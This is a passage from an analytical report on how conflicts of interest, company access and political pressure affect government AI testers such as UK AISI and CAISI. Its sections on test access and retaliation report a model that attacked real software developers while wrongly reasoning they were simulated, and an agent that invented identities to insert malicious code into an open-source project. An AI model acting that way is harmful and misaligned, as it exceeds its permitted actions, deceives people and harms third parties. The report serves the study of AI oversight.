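Shares that a tester keeps from an old job create a more direct stake. The usual remedy is to sell them, but this can take time. A recruit from Google DeepMind can sell shares in its parent company, Alphabet, on any trading day, but many Anthropic employees must wait until spring 2027 to sell most of theirs. If that restriction also applies to people who leave the company, a researcher who moved to UK AISI in December 2026 would still own part of a company whose models she was supposed to test. Her managers would have to keep her from testing Anthropic's models until she could sell.

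Friendships between testers and company engineers are harder to deal with, partly because they are useful. A tester who knows the engineers can find out in one call why a model keeps failing a test, and may learn that the test itself is at fault. But friendship also makes it easier to accept an engineer's explanation without checking it.

Testers may also share the industry's outlook, even if they own no shares and have lost touch with their old colleagues. People who learned their work at the same few companies may agree about which dangers are serious and how much risk is reasonable. That doesn't necessarily make them lenient. Irving and Leung came from safety and governance teams, whose members often disagree with their own managers. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving said he moved partly because coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, which is not a typical company position.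 A shared outlook could just as well make testers more worried than the public about some dangers and less curious about others.

Wei and colleagues (2024) collected expert opinion on industry influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States and counted how many interviews brought up each channel of influence:

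| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management: control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: deference to prestigious people and firms | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The counts show what worried these 17 people, not how often companies use each channel or how well it works. The interviews also dealt with American policy in general and took place before the US institute became CAISI. The top entry is still relevant to testing, because a former company researcher can bring the industry's agenda into a public body without lobbying for anyone, by testing for the dangers she already knows how to measure.

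The main reply to these worries is that only people with industry experience can do the work. Irving told UKTN (2024) that coordination between companies, government and civil society required "deep capability within government". MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it assembles the right skills. A tester who has never worked closely with a large model may not know how to get the best performance out of it, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

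This is a good argument for hiring some people from the companies, but it doesn't show that every tester has to come from one. Chris Summerfield, UK AISI's research director, was an Oxford professor, and specialists in biology or computer security can learn their subjects outside the AI industry. The argument also doesn't show that a former employee should judge her old company's models.

If a team is large enough, recusal can let it use the expertise of former developer employees without having them test their former employers' models. Suppose six people can lead a difficult hacking test, two from each of three developers. If each is recused from testing their former employer's models, four people remain available for every test. If only three people could lead the test and all came from the same developer, nobody would be left to lead it on that developer's models. CAISI is more likely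 to face this problem than UK AISI because it is smaller.

### Rules on interests and later jobs

British civil servants must declare shares and business interests that they could advance through their official position, and must stay out of decisions that affect those interests. Their department decides whether that is enough or whether they must sell the interests. For one or two years after leaving, depending on their rank, some need permission to take a new job. The department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

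The committee that vetted Sunak's job closed on 12 October 2025, three days after the date on his letter, according to a notice in the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*. The commission now handles such cases for senior officials and special advisers, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards handles them for former ministers.

In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies affected by the matter. It did not cover Anthropic shares while the company was private, but now that Anthropic is listed, a CAISI tester can own a few thousand dollars' worth and still test Claude. A separate rule generally keeps new officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency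 authorises them to take part.

EU officials must report potential conflicts before they are hired and while they are in their posts. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution about any new job, and the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Former senior officials generally may not lobby their old colleagues for a year. The EU AI Act also requires the panel of outside scientists who advise the AI Office to be independent of AI developers, and their declarations of interests are public.

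UK AISI, CAISI and the AI Office do not appear to publish anything similar for their testers. No public register shows which testers hold shares in a developer, which models each has agreed not to test, or where they go when they leave. The most senior American officials file public financial disclosures, but the forms most other federal staff file are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the rules are working well.

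Public testers keep some of their exercises secret because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. A tester who moves to a developer takes that knowledge with her, and rules written mainly for contracts and lobbying do not address this risk very well. She can use the knowledge without contacting the government, so a lobbying ban does not cover it. A ban on using confidential information does, but a breach would be hard to detect. The safest protection is probably for the public body to replace the exercises she knew.

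### Company money in public research

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, which began with £100 million of public money, according to TIME. Unlike a commercial auditor, it does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, which removes the most obvious financial conflict.

Companies do help to fund one of the institute's research programmes, the Alignment Project. The institute launched it in July 2025 to pay outside researchers to study how to keep advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. Its first backers included Anthropic and Amazon, alongside a Canadian government institute and several charities and public agencies. The project began with £15 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered researchers up to £5 million in computing credits. In February 2026 the British government announced that the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of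 the total. Amazon has a second interest as a major investor in Anthropic.

The grants pay for research by outsiders, not for the staff who test Claude or ChatGPT, so the institute could still test models if every company withdrew. The fund is small compared with the institute's own budget. But a company that pays for research may influence which questions researchers study, which is close to what ten of Wei's experts called academic capture. An academic hoping for a second grant might hesitate to publish an attack on a donor. How serious this is depends largely on whether the companies have any say in choosing projects.

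In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw on published research and 14 expert interviews to propose an international body that would watch for AI systems operating outside human control and take no industry money. They rank sustained funding from outside the industry above every other structural change they considered. The body doesn't exist yet, and they don't present their recommendation as evidence that company money has distorted UK AISI's work.

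Free computing and model access can tie researchers to a supplier more closely than cash does. Researchers can spend a cash grant on any company's products, but credits work only with the donor's. Once a laboratory has built its software around one model, switching takes effort, and the donor can decline to renew the credits. The credits may also cost the donor much less than their stated value. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the government's new biosecurity laboratory credits worth up to about three times UK AISI's annual budget. The laboratory does not test models for the institute, but the government that publishes the institute's findings will have received a valuable gift from two of the companies the institute tests.

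A research agreement can create a tie even when neither side pays the other. The AI Security Institute promotes its memorandum with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, on its website under the heading "Deepening our partnership". Under the agreement, the company shares models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two publish research together, including on how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

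The institute probably learns things from research with Google that it could not learn from a short test before a launch. But if its scientists help Google develop a monitoring method, and Google then relies on that method to argue that a model is safe, the institute may have to decide whether the method is good enough. Its scientists would then be judging their own work as well as Google's. Assigning the review to staff who took no part in the research would solve most of the problem, if the institute had enough of them.

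### A ministry that tests AI and promotes it

Until 2026 UK AISI belonged to a ministry whose job included attracting AI companies to Britain. In February 2025 that ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic, which is not legally binding. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the memorandum covers research with UK AISI on the abilities and security risks of AI, the use of Claude in public services, and support for British start-ups with Anthropic's tools. The government signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, covering cooperation with the institute, possible investment in data centres, and the use of AI in public services.

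If the institute then found that Claude was easy to turn against its users, the ministry would want to know, because it planned to offer Claude to citizens. It would also have reasons to prefer a quiet fix to a public warning, which would embarrass the ministers who had announced the partnership and might annoy a company they hoped would invest. TIME noted in January 2025 that the government had an incentive not to antagonise the heads of AI companies, who could expand or withdraw a local industry that ministers were counting on for growth. Testers would not profit personally, but the ministry's conflict of interest would affect them through the people who set their budget and approve their publications.

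In July 2026 the government broke up the ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government that will run AI strategy and look for ways to use the technology to grow the economy and improve public services. The Cabinet Office also took charge of getting the civil service to use AI.

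So the move did not separate testing from promotion, because the institute now belongs to a department that has to persuade other departments to adopt the products the institute tests. The move also brought the institute closer to the prime minister, which may help its warnings reach someone who can act on them.

Individual people have also done both jobs. While Leung was the institute's chief technology officer, her work as the prime minister's adviser also covered economic growth. When she stepped back in September 2026, the AI minister thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the construction of data centres (Cabinet Office). She still has a role in both, though no longer full-time, as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

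Ministers can answer that growth and honest testing support each other. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. On this view, a government that wants growth needs a tester that the public believes. The argument is persuasive in the long term but weaker in the short term, because the benefit of a trusted institute builds up slowly across the whole economy, while a minister who publishes a damaging finding in the week of an investment announcement faces the consequences immediately.

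Some proposals would give the institute a commercial role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry of firms that test and certify AI, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would supply the industry's standard testing software, help firms become trusted providers and advise on what the government should buy from them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit. The new role would also give the institute a reason to defend its methods, because publicly admitting that current tests miss serious dangers would hurt the firms it had helped create.

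## How far do public evaluators depend on the companies for access?

Government testers need the developer's agreement to test the strongest American models, because the weights are private. In September 2026, the British testers turned out to need the US government's agreement as well. A company that chooses what testers see can affect their findings even if none of them has worked there or hopes to.

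### What each level of access lets a tester find

The most basic form of access is a chat window or a programming interface, which lets a tester's own software send the model questions and collect its answers. Either is enough to give a model a hundred hacking exercises or to try out jailbreaks. But the model runs on the company's computers, so the company could watch the tests, and the testers have to trust that they are testing the version that will go on sale.

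Testers learn more about a model's abilities from a version without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that block suspicious questions and answers. Suppose a model with all its safeguards refuses 90 of the hundred hacking exercises and completes six of the other ten. The testers learn something about the safeguards but very little about whether the model could have completed the 90 it refused. With the safeguards off, it might complete 70 of the hundred. That figure matters because safeguards can fail, for example if a criminal finds a jailbreak or a foreign government steals the model.

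In July 2026, UK AISI was testing a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 without safety filters when the model targeted real software developers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The incident also shows the value of seeing the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation and examined what the model wrote. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

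The researchers would have had trouble telling from the model's actions alone whether it had mistaken real people for part of a test or had attacked them regardless. The model's reasoning does not settle the question either, because a model that writes bad justifications for its actions is not a reliable source on its own motives. But the researchers could compare that reasoning with the model's direct answers.

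With a copy of the model's weights, testers can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch. They can retrain it to remove its refusals or to bring out an ability it does not normally display. They can record the calculations inside the model as it answers and look for signs that it recognises a test. They can also use better tests invented later, even if the developer has stopped cooperating. This takes specialists, a lot of computing power and very good security. A developer can allow some of this work on its own computers without handing over the weights.

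Company documents can reveal things that no test of a finished model would. Training records might show, for example, that an earlier version tried to escape its test environment and that engineers then trained it until the attempts stopped. Testers who saw only the final version would find a well-behaved model and would not know they had a reason to look harder. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations it does not offer the public, and internal security information. The researchers had also worked with early safeguards and data from Anthropic's classifiers.

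### The British negotiation of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. According to TIME, officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details. Nobody yet knew whether Britain would receive the models' weights, whether the models would run on secure government machines, or whether officials would only get a link to a model running on a company's computers.

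The government asked for the weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and the companies had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if they gave one government a copy, many others, including undemocratic ones, would ask for the same. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. TIME reported that they had come to believe it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk the access the institute relied on.

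A second dispute was about the privacy of the tests. If testers connected to company computers, employees could read the test questions, and some researchers worried that a company might then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The testers asked about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, on the theory that a model able to design advanced experiments with the harmless virus could do the same with the dangerous one.

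The compromise gave the institute real protection, although the institute had to trust the companies' assurance that they kept no logs. It is unclear how much of the arrangement survives. Ticong reported that after the July 2026 incident, Anthropic tightened its monitoring of outside security tests and began reviewing UK AISI's transcripts. A company has good reason to monitor a test in which its model might attack strangers, but closer monitoring also lets it learn more about how the institute tests.

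Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME in January 2025, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He said this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system, but did not rule out asking for weights again, "more intensely", if the institute needed them. At the time, it had neither the infrastructure nor the specialists to make much use of them, so giving up the request had made little practical difference.

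### What is public about the American agreements

The American institute, now CAISI, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships continued under updated memorandums, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and the official announcement described them as renegotiated.

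Neither the original agreements nor the new versions appear to be public, so outsiders don't know what levels of access the companies promised, how long CAISI gets for its tests, or whether a company may read a report before publication, ask for cuts or delay it. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks after the model did, and several rules could explain that gap.

The effect of letting companies review reports before publication depends on the exact rule. Universities often give a company that sponsors research a month or two to read a paper before publication and ask for trade secrets to be removed. A similar clause for CAISI would do little harm if officials decided what counted as a secret. If the company had to consent to publication, it would have a veto, though only over reports that the government was willing to publish. Even a fixed delay could help a developer,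 since a warning that appears three months after a launch may concern a model that customers have already replaced.

Britain's published memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave the detailed terms of testing open. TIME wrote that UK AISI cites both security and intellectual property when it withholds results or information on whether companies acted on them. When a report leaves something out, readers usually cannot tell whether the omission was meant to protect the public's security or the company's intellectual property.

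CAISI's agreements remain voluntary, but refusing to cooperate has become riskier for American developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5, within days of their launch. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman complied but told employees that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

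In August officials met technology executives to finalise a security review that would cover unreleased models from companies that keep their weights private. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether or when the White House would publish the details. CNBC reported that the government was also deciding which organisations could use the companies' most restricted models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

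A developer that refused CAISI access under these conditions would risk delaying its launch. CAISI therefore depends less on the companies' goodwill than UK AISI does, and more on the White House's interest in its work.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

British testers had seen Anthropic's earlier models before their release. In April 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, the first model in the series, and it helped to test Mythos 5 before the June launch. In the autumn the pattern broke:

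- On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, and the institute did test that model beforehand.
- By 9 September the Financial Times had reported the omission. It was the first time that the institute had been absent from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).
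- On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them.
- On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this behind the scenes, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).
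- On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. The model's system card, in which the company describes its tests, has a section on testing by UK AISI, as the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows. This suggests that the institute's access had resumed.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it had not received Mythos 5.1, but said that it had tested Astra and kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" (Koopman, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, 2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible".

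The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed officials in the United States and Britain. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The evidence for the reversal is weaker. It comes from The Telegraph, and the companies and President Trump's representatives did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

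Other claims are suspicions or inferences. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that in early September, before the request was publicly known, British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. It is also uncertain whether the three models released on 22 September reached the institute in time. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that Britain would not get to test them, but neither company had replied to his questions.

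The British institute's testers could presumably still use Anthropic's new model as any customer could, because Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general sale the same day, is the same underlying model with more safeguards. But they lost the chance to try the less restricted version, and to report problems in time for Anthropic to fix them before the launch.

### Was it Anthropic's decision or Washington's?

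The evidence that Washington made the decision is fairly strong. An American official called the request standing policy, "because they're American companies". Anthropic's statement tied wider access to talks with the government. Washington later changed the decision, reportedly because of Narayan's lobbying, and the institute's tests then appeared in Anthropic's next system card. Both companies had also seen from the export controls in June what the government could do if they ignored a request. When Britain sought an exemption from those controls, White House officials signalled "zero chance" of one, according to Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026).

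Some details fit less well. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it may have reached Anthropic after the company had decided whom to include on 1 September. UK AISI also tested Astra, even though OpenAI is American too. The official's account can explain this if US agencies had finished with Astra early enough for Britain to test it, but there is no public evidence that they had. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet the institute was still allowed to test it.

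The White House probably decided the matter in September, and Anthropic complied with a request it could not easily refuse. But the two explanations are compatible. A British tester needs the company to offer the model and the American government not to object, so either can stop a test alone. In 2023 the companies refused access to weights without Washington's help.

A tester afraid of annoying the White House might avoid publishing anything that supports regulating American companies. That is a broader concern than a tester going easy on Claude for fear of annoying Anthropic. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testing bodies as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute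 beyond the next two years "unserious", The Next Web reported.

### Could the fear of losing access soften a report?

A tester who depends on access that companies grant voluntarily has a reason to soften her reports, even if she is honest. Suppose the head of a public institute believes that a blunt report would raise the chance of losing access to a company's next model from one in twenty to one in five. She expects that model to be more dangerous than this one. She might sincerely conclude that the public is safer if she words the report gently, tells the company everything in private and keeps her access. If she reasons the same way about each new model, she will never publish a blunt report.

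A company can put pressure on a public evaluator without threatening her or refusing a test. It can offer one week with the next model instead of the usual four, leave out the version without safeguards, or take a long time to answer emails. Each of these has an innocent explanation, such as a tight schedule, and she could not easily prove otherwise. In 2023, British officials concluded that they had to keep the companies friendly, which shows that a motive for restraint exists, but not that anyone has changed a finding because of it.

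Defenders of the institutes can reply that companies need the testers too. Government specialists have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot easily hire, and Anthropic has used their findings to improve its defences. Outside tests also give a company credibility. According to Quartz, Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request.

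Excluding a tester can also embarrass a company. The Financial Times reported the omission of UK AISI within about a week of the Mythos 5.1 launch, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent". If companies refused access often enough, Parliament might make testing compulsory, which the companies would probably like less than the present system.

These are good reasons for a company to stay on good terms with some government testers, but they protect UK AISI less than they seem to. Anthropic could get credibility from CAISI or a private evaluator instead. Brundage noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so replacing it would mean weaker tests, but a company that mainly wants to mention outside testing in its launch announcement might not mind. That mention helps the company most when the tester has a reputation for toughness and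 finds nothing terrible in the model.

The companies' need for help probably does more to keep an institute candid in private than in public. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw has every reason to want a full and blunt account of it, but her employer has much less interest in seeing that account published. Dependence on access is therefore likely to distort what an institute tells the public more than what it tells the developer.

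### Has a company withdrawn access after a critical report?

No publicly known case shows that a developer cut off a government tester because of a critical report. The closest is Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic left UK AISI out a few weeks after the institute reported on the July incident in August 2026. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one, an agent built on the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

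Several facts count against retaliation, though the timing alone would make it a natural suspicion. The White House request is a better-supported explanation. The institute's testers had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions in August, and OpenAI still let them test Astra. UK AISI then published its further investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal. This second critical report gave Anthropic another occasion to retaliate, but UK AISI's tests still appeared in the system card for Mythos 5.2 in November.

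After the incident, Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment, Ticong reported. This was a reasonable response to a model that had targeted strangers. The institute had switched on internet access and turned off the company's cyber safeguards for the test, so some of the lessons were about its own set-up. But the restrictions also meant that outside testers could do less for a while after a finding that embarrassed the company, and an observer who knew only that could not tell whether the company was being cautious or punishing them.

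The lack of a proven case of retaliation is only weak reassurance. Quiet retaliation, such as allowing less time for a test, would seldom be reported in the press. And if testers soften their reports to avoid losing access, companies have no reason to withdraw it. The record would therefore look the same whether testers were fearless and companies tolerant, or testers were too timid to provoke them. The October report on Mythos 5 is more informative, because the institute published it soon after learning how easily it could lose access.

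### What a legal right to access changes

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the conclusion from the Mythos 5.1 dispute that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the institute still works by agreement. In the EU, four articles of the AI Act set out the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which the AI Office exercises:

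- Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to check whether they comply.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
- Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
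- Under Article 101 it can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information. The 3 per cent ceiling would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and small companies can still face fines of up to €15 million.

These powers took effect in August 2026. An official who has them has much less reason to worry about displeasing a company, because the company must still answer her next request even if it disliked her last report.

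However, the right is narrower than the access UK AISI has sometimes had by agreement. The Commission can use Article 92 when documents have not given it enough information to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, and it must state its reasons. Article 92 does not explicitly mention weights, and nobody has yet tested in court what "further appropriate technical means" covers. A company could also do only what a request requires and offer none of the informal help that makes a test work well, such as having an engineer explain why the model keeps crashing.

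Timing is another limit, because it is disputed how far the Act covers models that are not yet on the European market. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could have argued that it had not placed that version on the EU market. The Commission's best response would probably have been to demand access through Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model, if Anthropic was selling it in Europe. The Commission would find it even harder to justify demanding access to models that a company uses only internally.

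So far the office has used the milder powers, such as requests for information. There appears to be no public case of it using Article 92 to obtain a model or fining a developer for refusing to provide one.

The clearest recent example of European access is that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation and still did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and cannot use that office's powers under the AI Act. Its wait shows how slow access to an American model can be for a European body without those powers, but it is not evidence that the powers have failed.

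Even if European law gave the Commission a right to access, the US government could still influence whether a company shared its model. If the Commission demanded a model that the US government had told the company not to share, the company would have to choose between a European fine and a conflict with its own government. A request from the White House would be a weak excuse in a European court. A formal export control like the one in June would put the company in a much harder position, because obeying the Commission could mean breaking American law.

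## Can the government that owns the evaluator bend its work?

A government that can ask companies to keep a model from foreign testers has even more power over its own testers. It chooses who runs the testing body, sets its budget and tasks, and can order its staff not to publish. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a founding law that limits these powers. Since 2025, American officials have used several of these powers over CAISI, though it is often unclear whether they wanted to help a company, punish one or keep dangerous information secret.

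### What a state stands to gain from a verdict

Governments want their own AI companies to beat foreign ones, and a public warning about a domestic model can help its rivals. The US government has written this interest into CAISI's duties, which include defending American technology against foreign regulation.

The government is also a customer of AI companies. In November 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's job is to put AI tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April, according to an Axios report cited in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The NSA protects American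 networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that hacks unusually well is both a threat and a useful tool to it. Since June the NSA has also shared responsibility for the government's classified tests of hacking ability. The agency's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026).

Buying AI models can make a government more honest about their faults, because it doesn't want a faulty product. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement to support tests of models for the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. But once officials have signed a contract and told staff to use a model, bad news about it reflects badly on them.

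A government could also become a part-owner of AI companies. President Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in them, as the government did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI. If that happened, CAISI would be testing companies that its own government partly owned.

Elected leaders also like some companies more than others. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). According to the same article, some developers made sizable donations to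 Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Officials testing models that spring might have had a reason to be too harsh on Claude and too gentle on donors' models.

### An unpublished report and a new name

Political caution at NIST began before Trump returned to office. In autumn 2024 outside researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise, attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and wrote a report on their findings. NIST never published the report. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the timing, January 2025.

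Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming administration, according to The Decoder. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared this to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

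If these accounts are right, nobody in the new administration had to give an order, because officials guessed what their next superiors would dislike. Their guess may have been only partly right, since Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of red-teaming but also directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its guidance on AI risk.

CAISI's renaming in June 2025 was an open political decision. MeriTalk pointed out that the new name left out the word "safety". It also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

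CAISI kept testing for dangerous abilities after it was renamed, so the new name is weak evidence that its measurements became less honest. The new mission matters more, because a focus on "demonstrable" risks could leave out dangers that are still hard to demonstrate, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Lutnick, the minister in charge, had also said publicly that he considered some earlier concerns to be censorship, and every tester would have known his view.

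### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. The department told Mitchell that it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still being hired, and that Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, would bring the scientific leadership the job needed. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

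A government could reasonably hesitate to let someone who had just left Anthropic decide how hard to test its models, but Burns could have addressed that concern by staying out of decisions about Anthropic and OpenAI. In its statement to Mitchell, the department did not mention a conflict of interest. The Post's account fits better with a different reason, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which was then two months old. If that was the reason, the government imposed a political test on the head of a technical body, and candidates for later posts would have noticed.

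Fall announced his resignation on 20 July. A Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In November the centre still had only an acting head.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. His letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), cites reports that the White House had abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall, and asks for the specific justification for each removal. The evidence that Burns was ousted is much stronger than the evidence for Fall, who may have been pushed out, left in frustration, or simply finished a temporary job. Whatever the reason, the body has had three heads in four months, so nobody there has the standing to resist a minister.

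### The order to stop publishing

On 5 May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general page. TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* raised the possibility that people within the government disagreed about how to deal with the companies. The department does not appear to have given a reason, and there is no public indication that the agreements ended.

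On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. It also assigned classified testing of hacking ability to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order.

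The officials were worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But the Journal also described a struggle over responsibilities that involved Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

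The companies do not seem to have asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. The episode looks more like one part of the government taking control from another than like the industry silencing CAISI.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", though he accepted the need for security and for the NSA's involvement. His argument was about American competitiveness, and it would be a stronger case for publishing reports on Chinese models than for publishing a report that embarrassed OpenAI.

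### Closer to the White House

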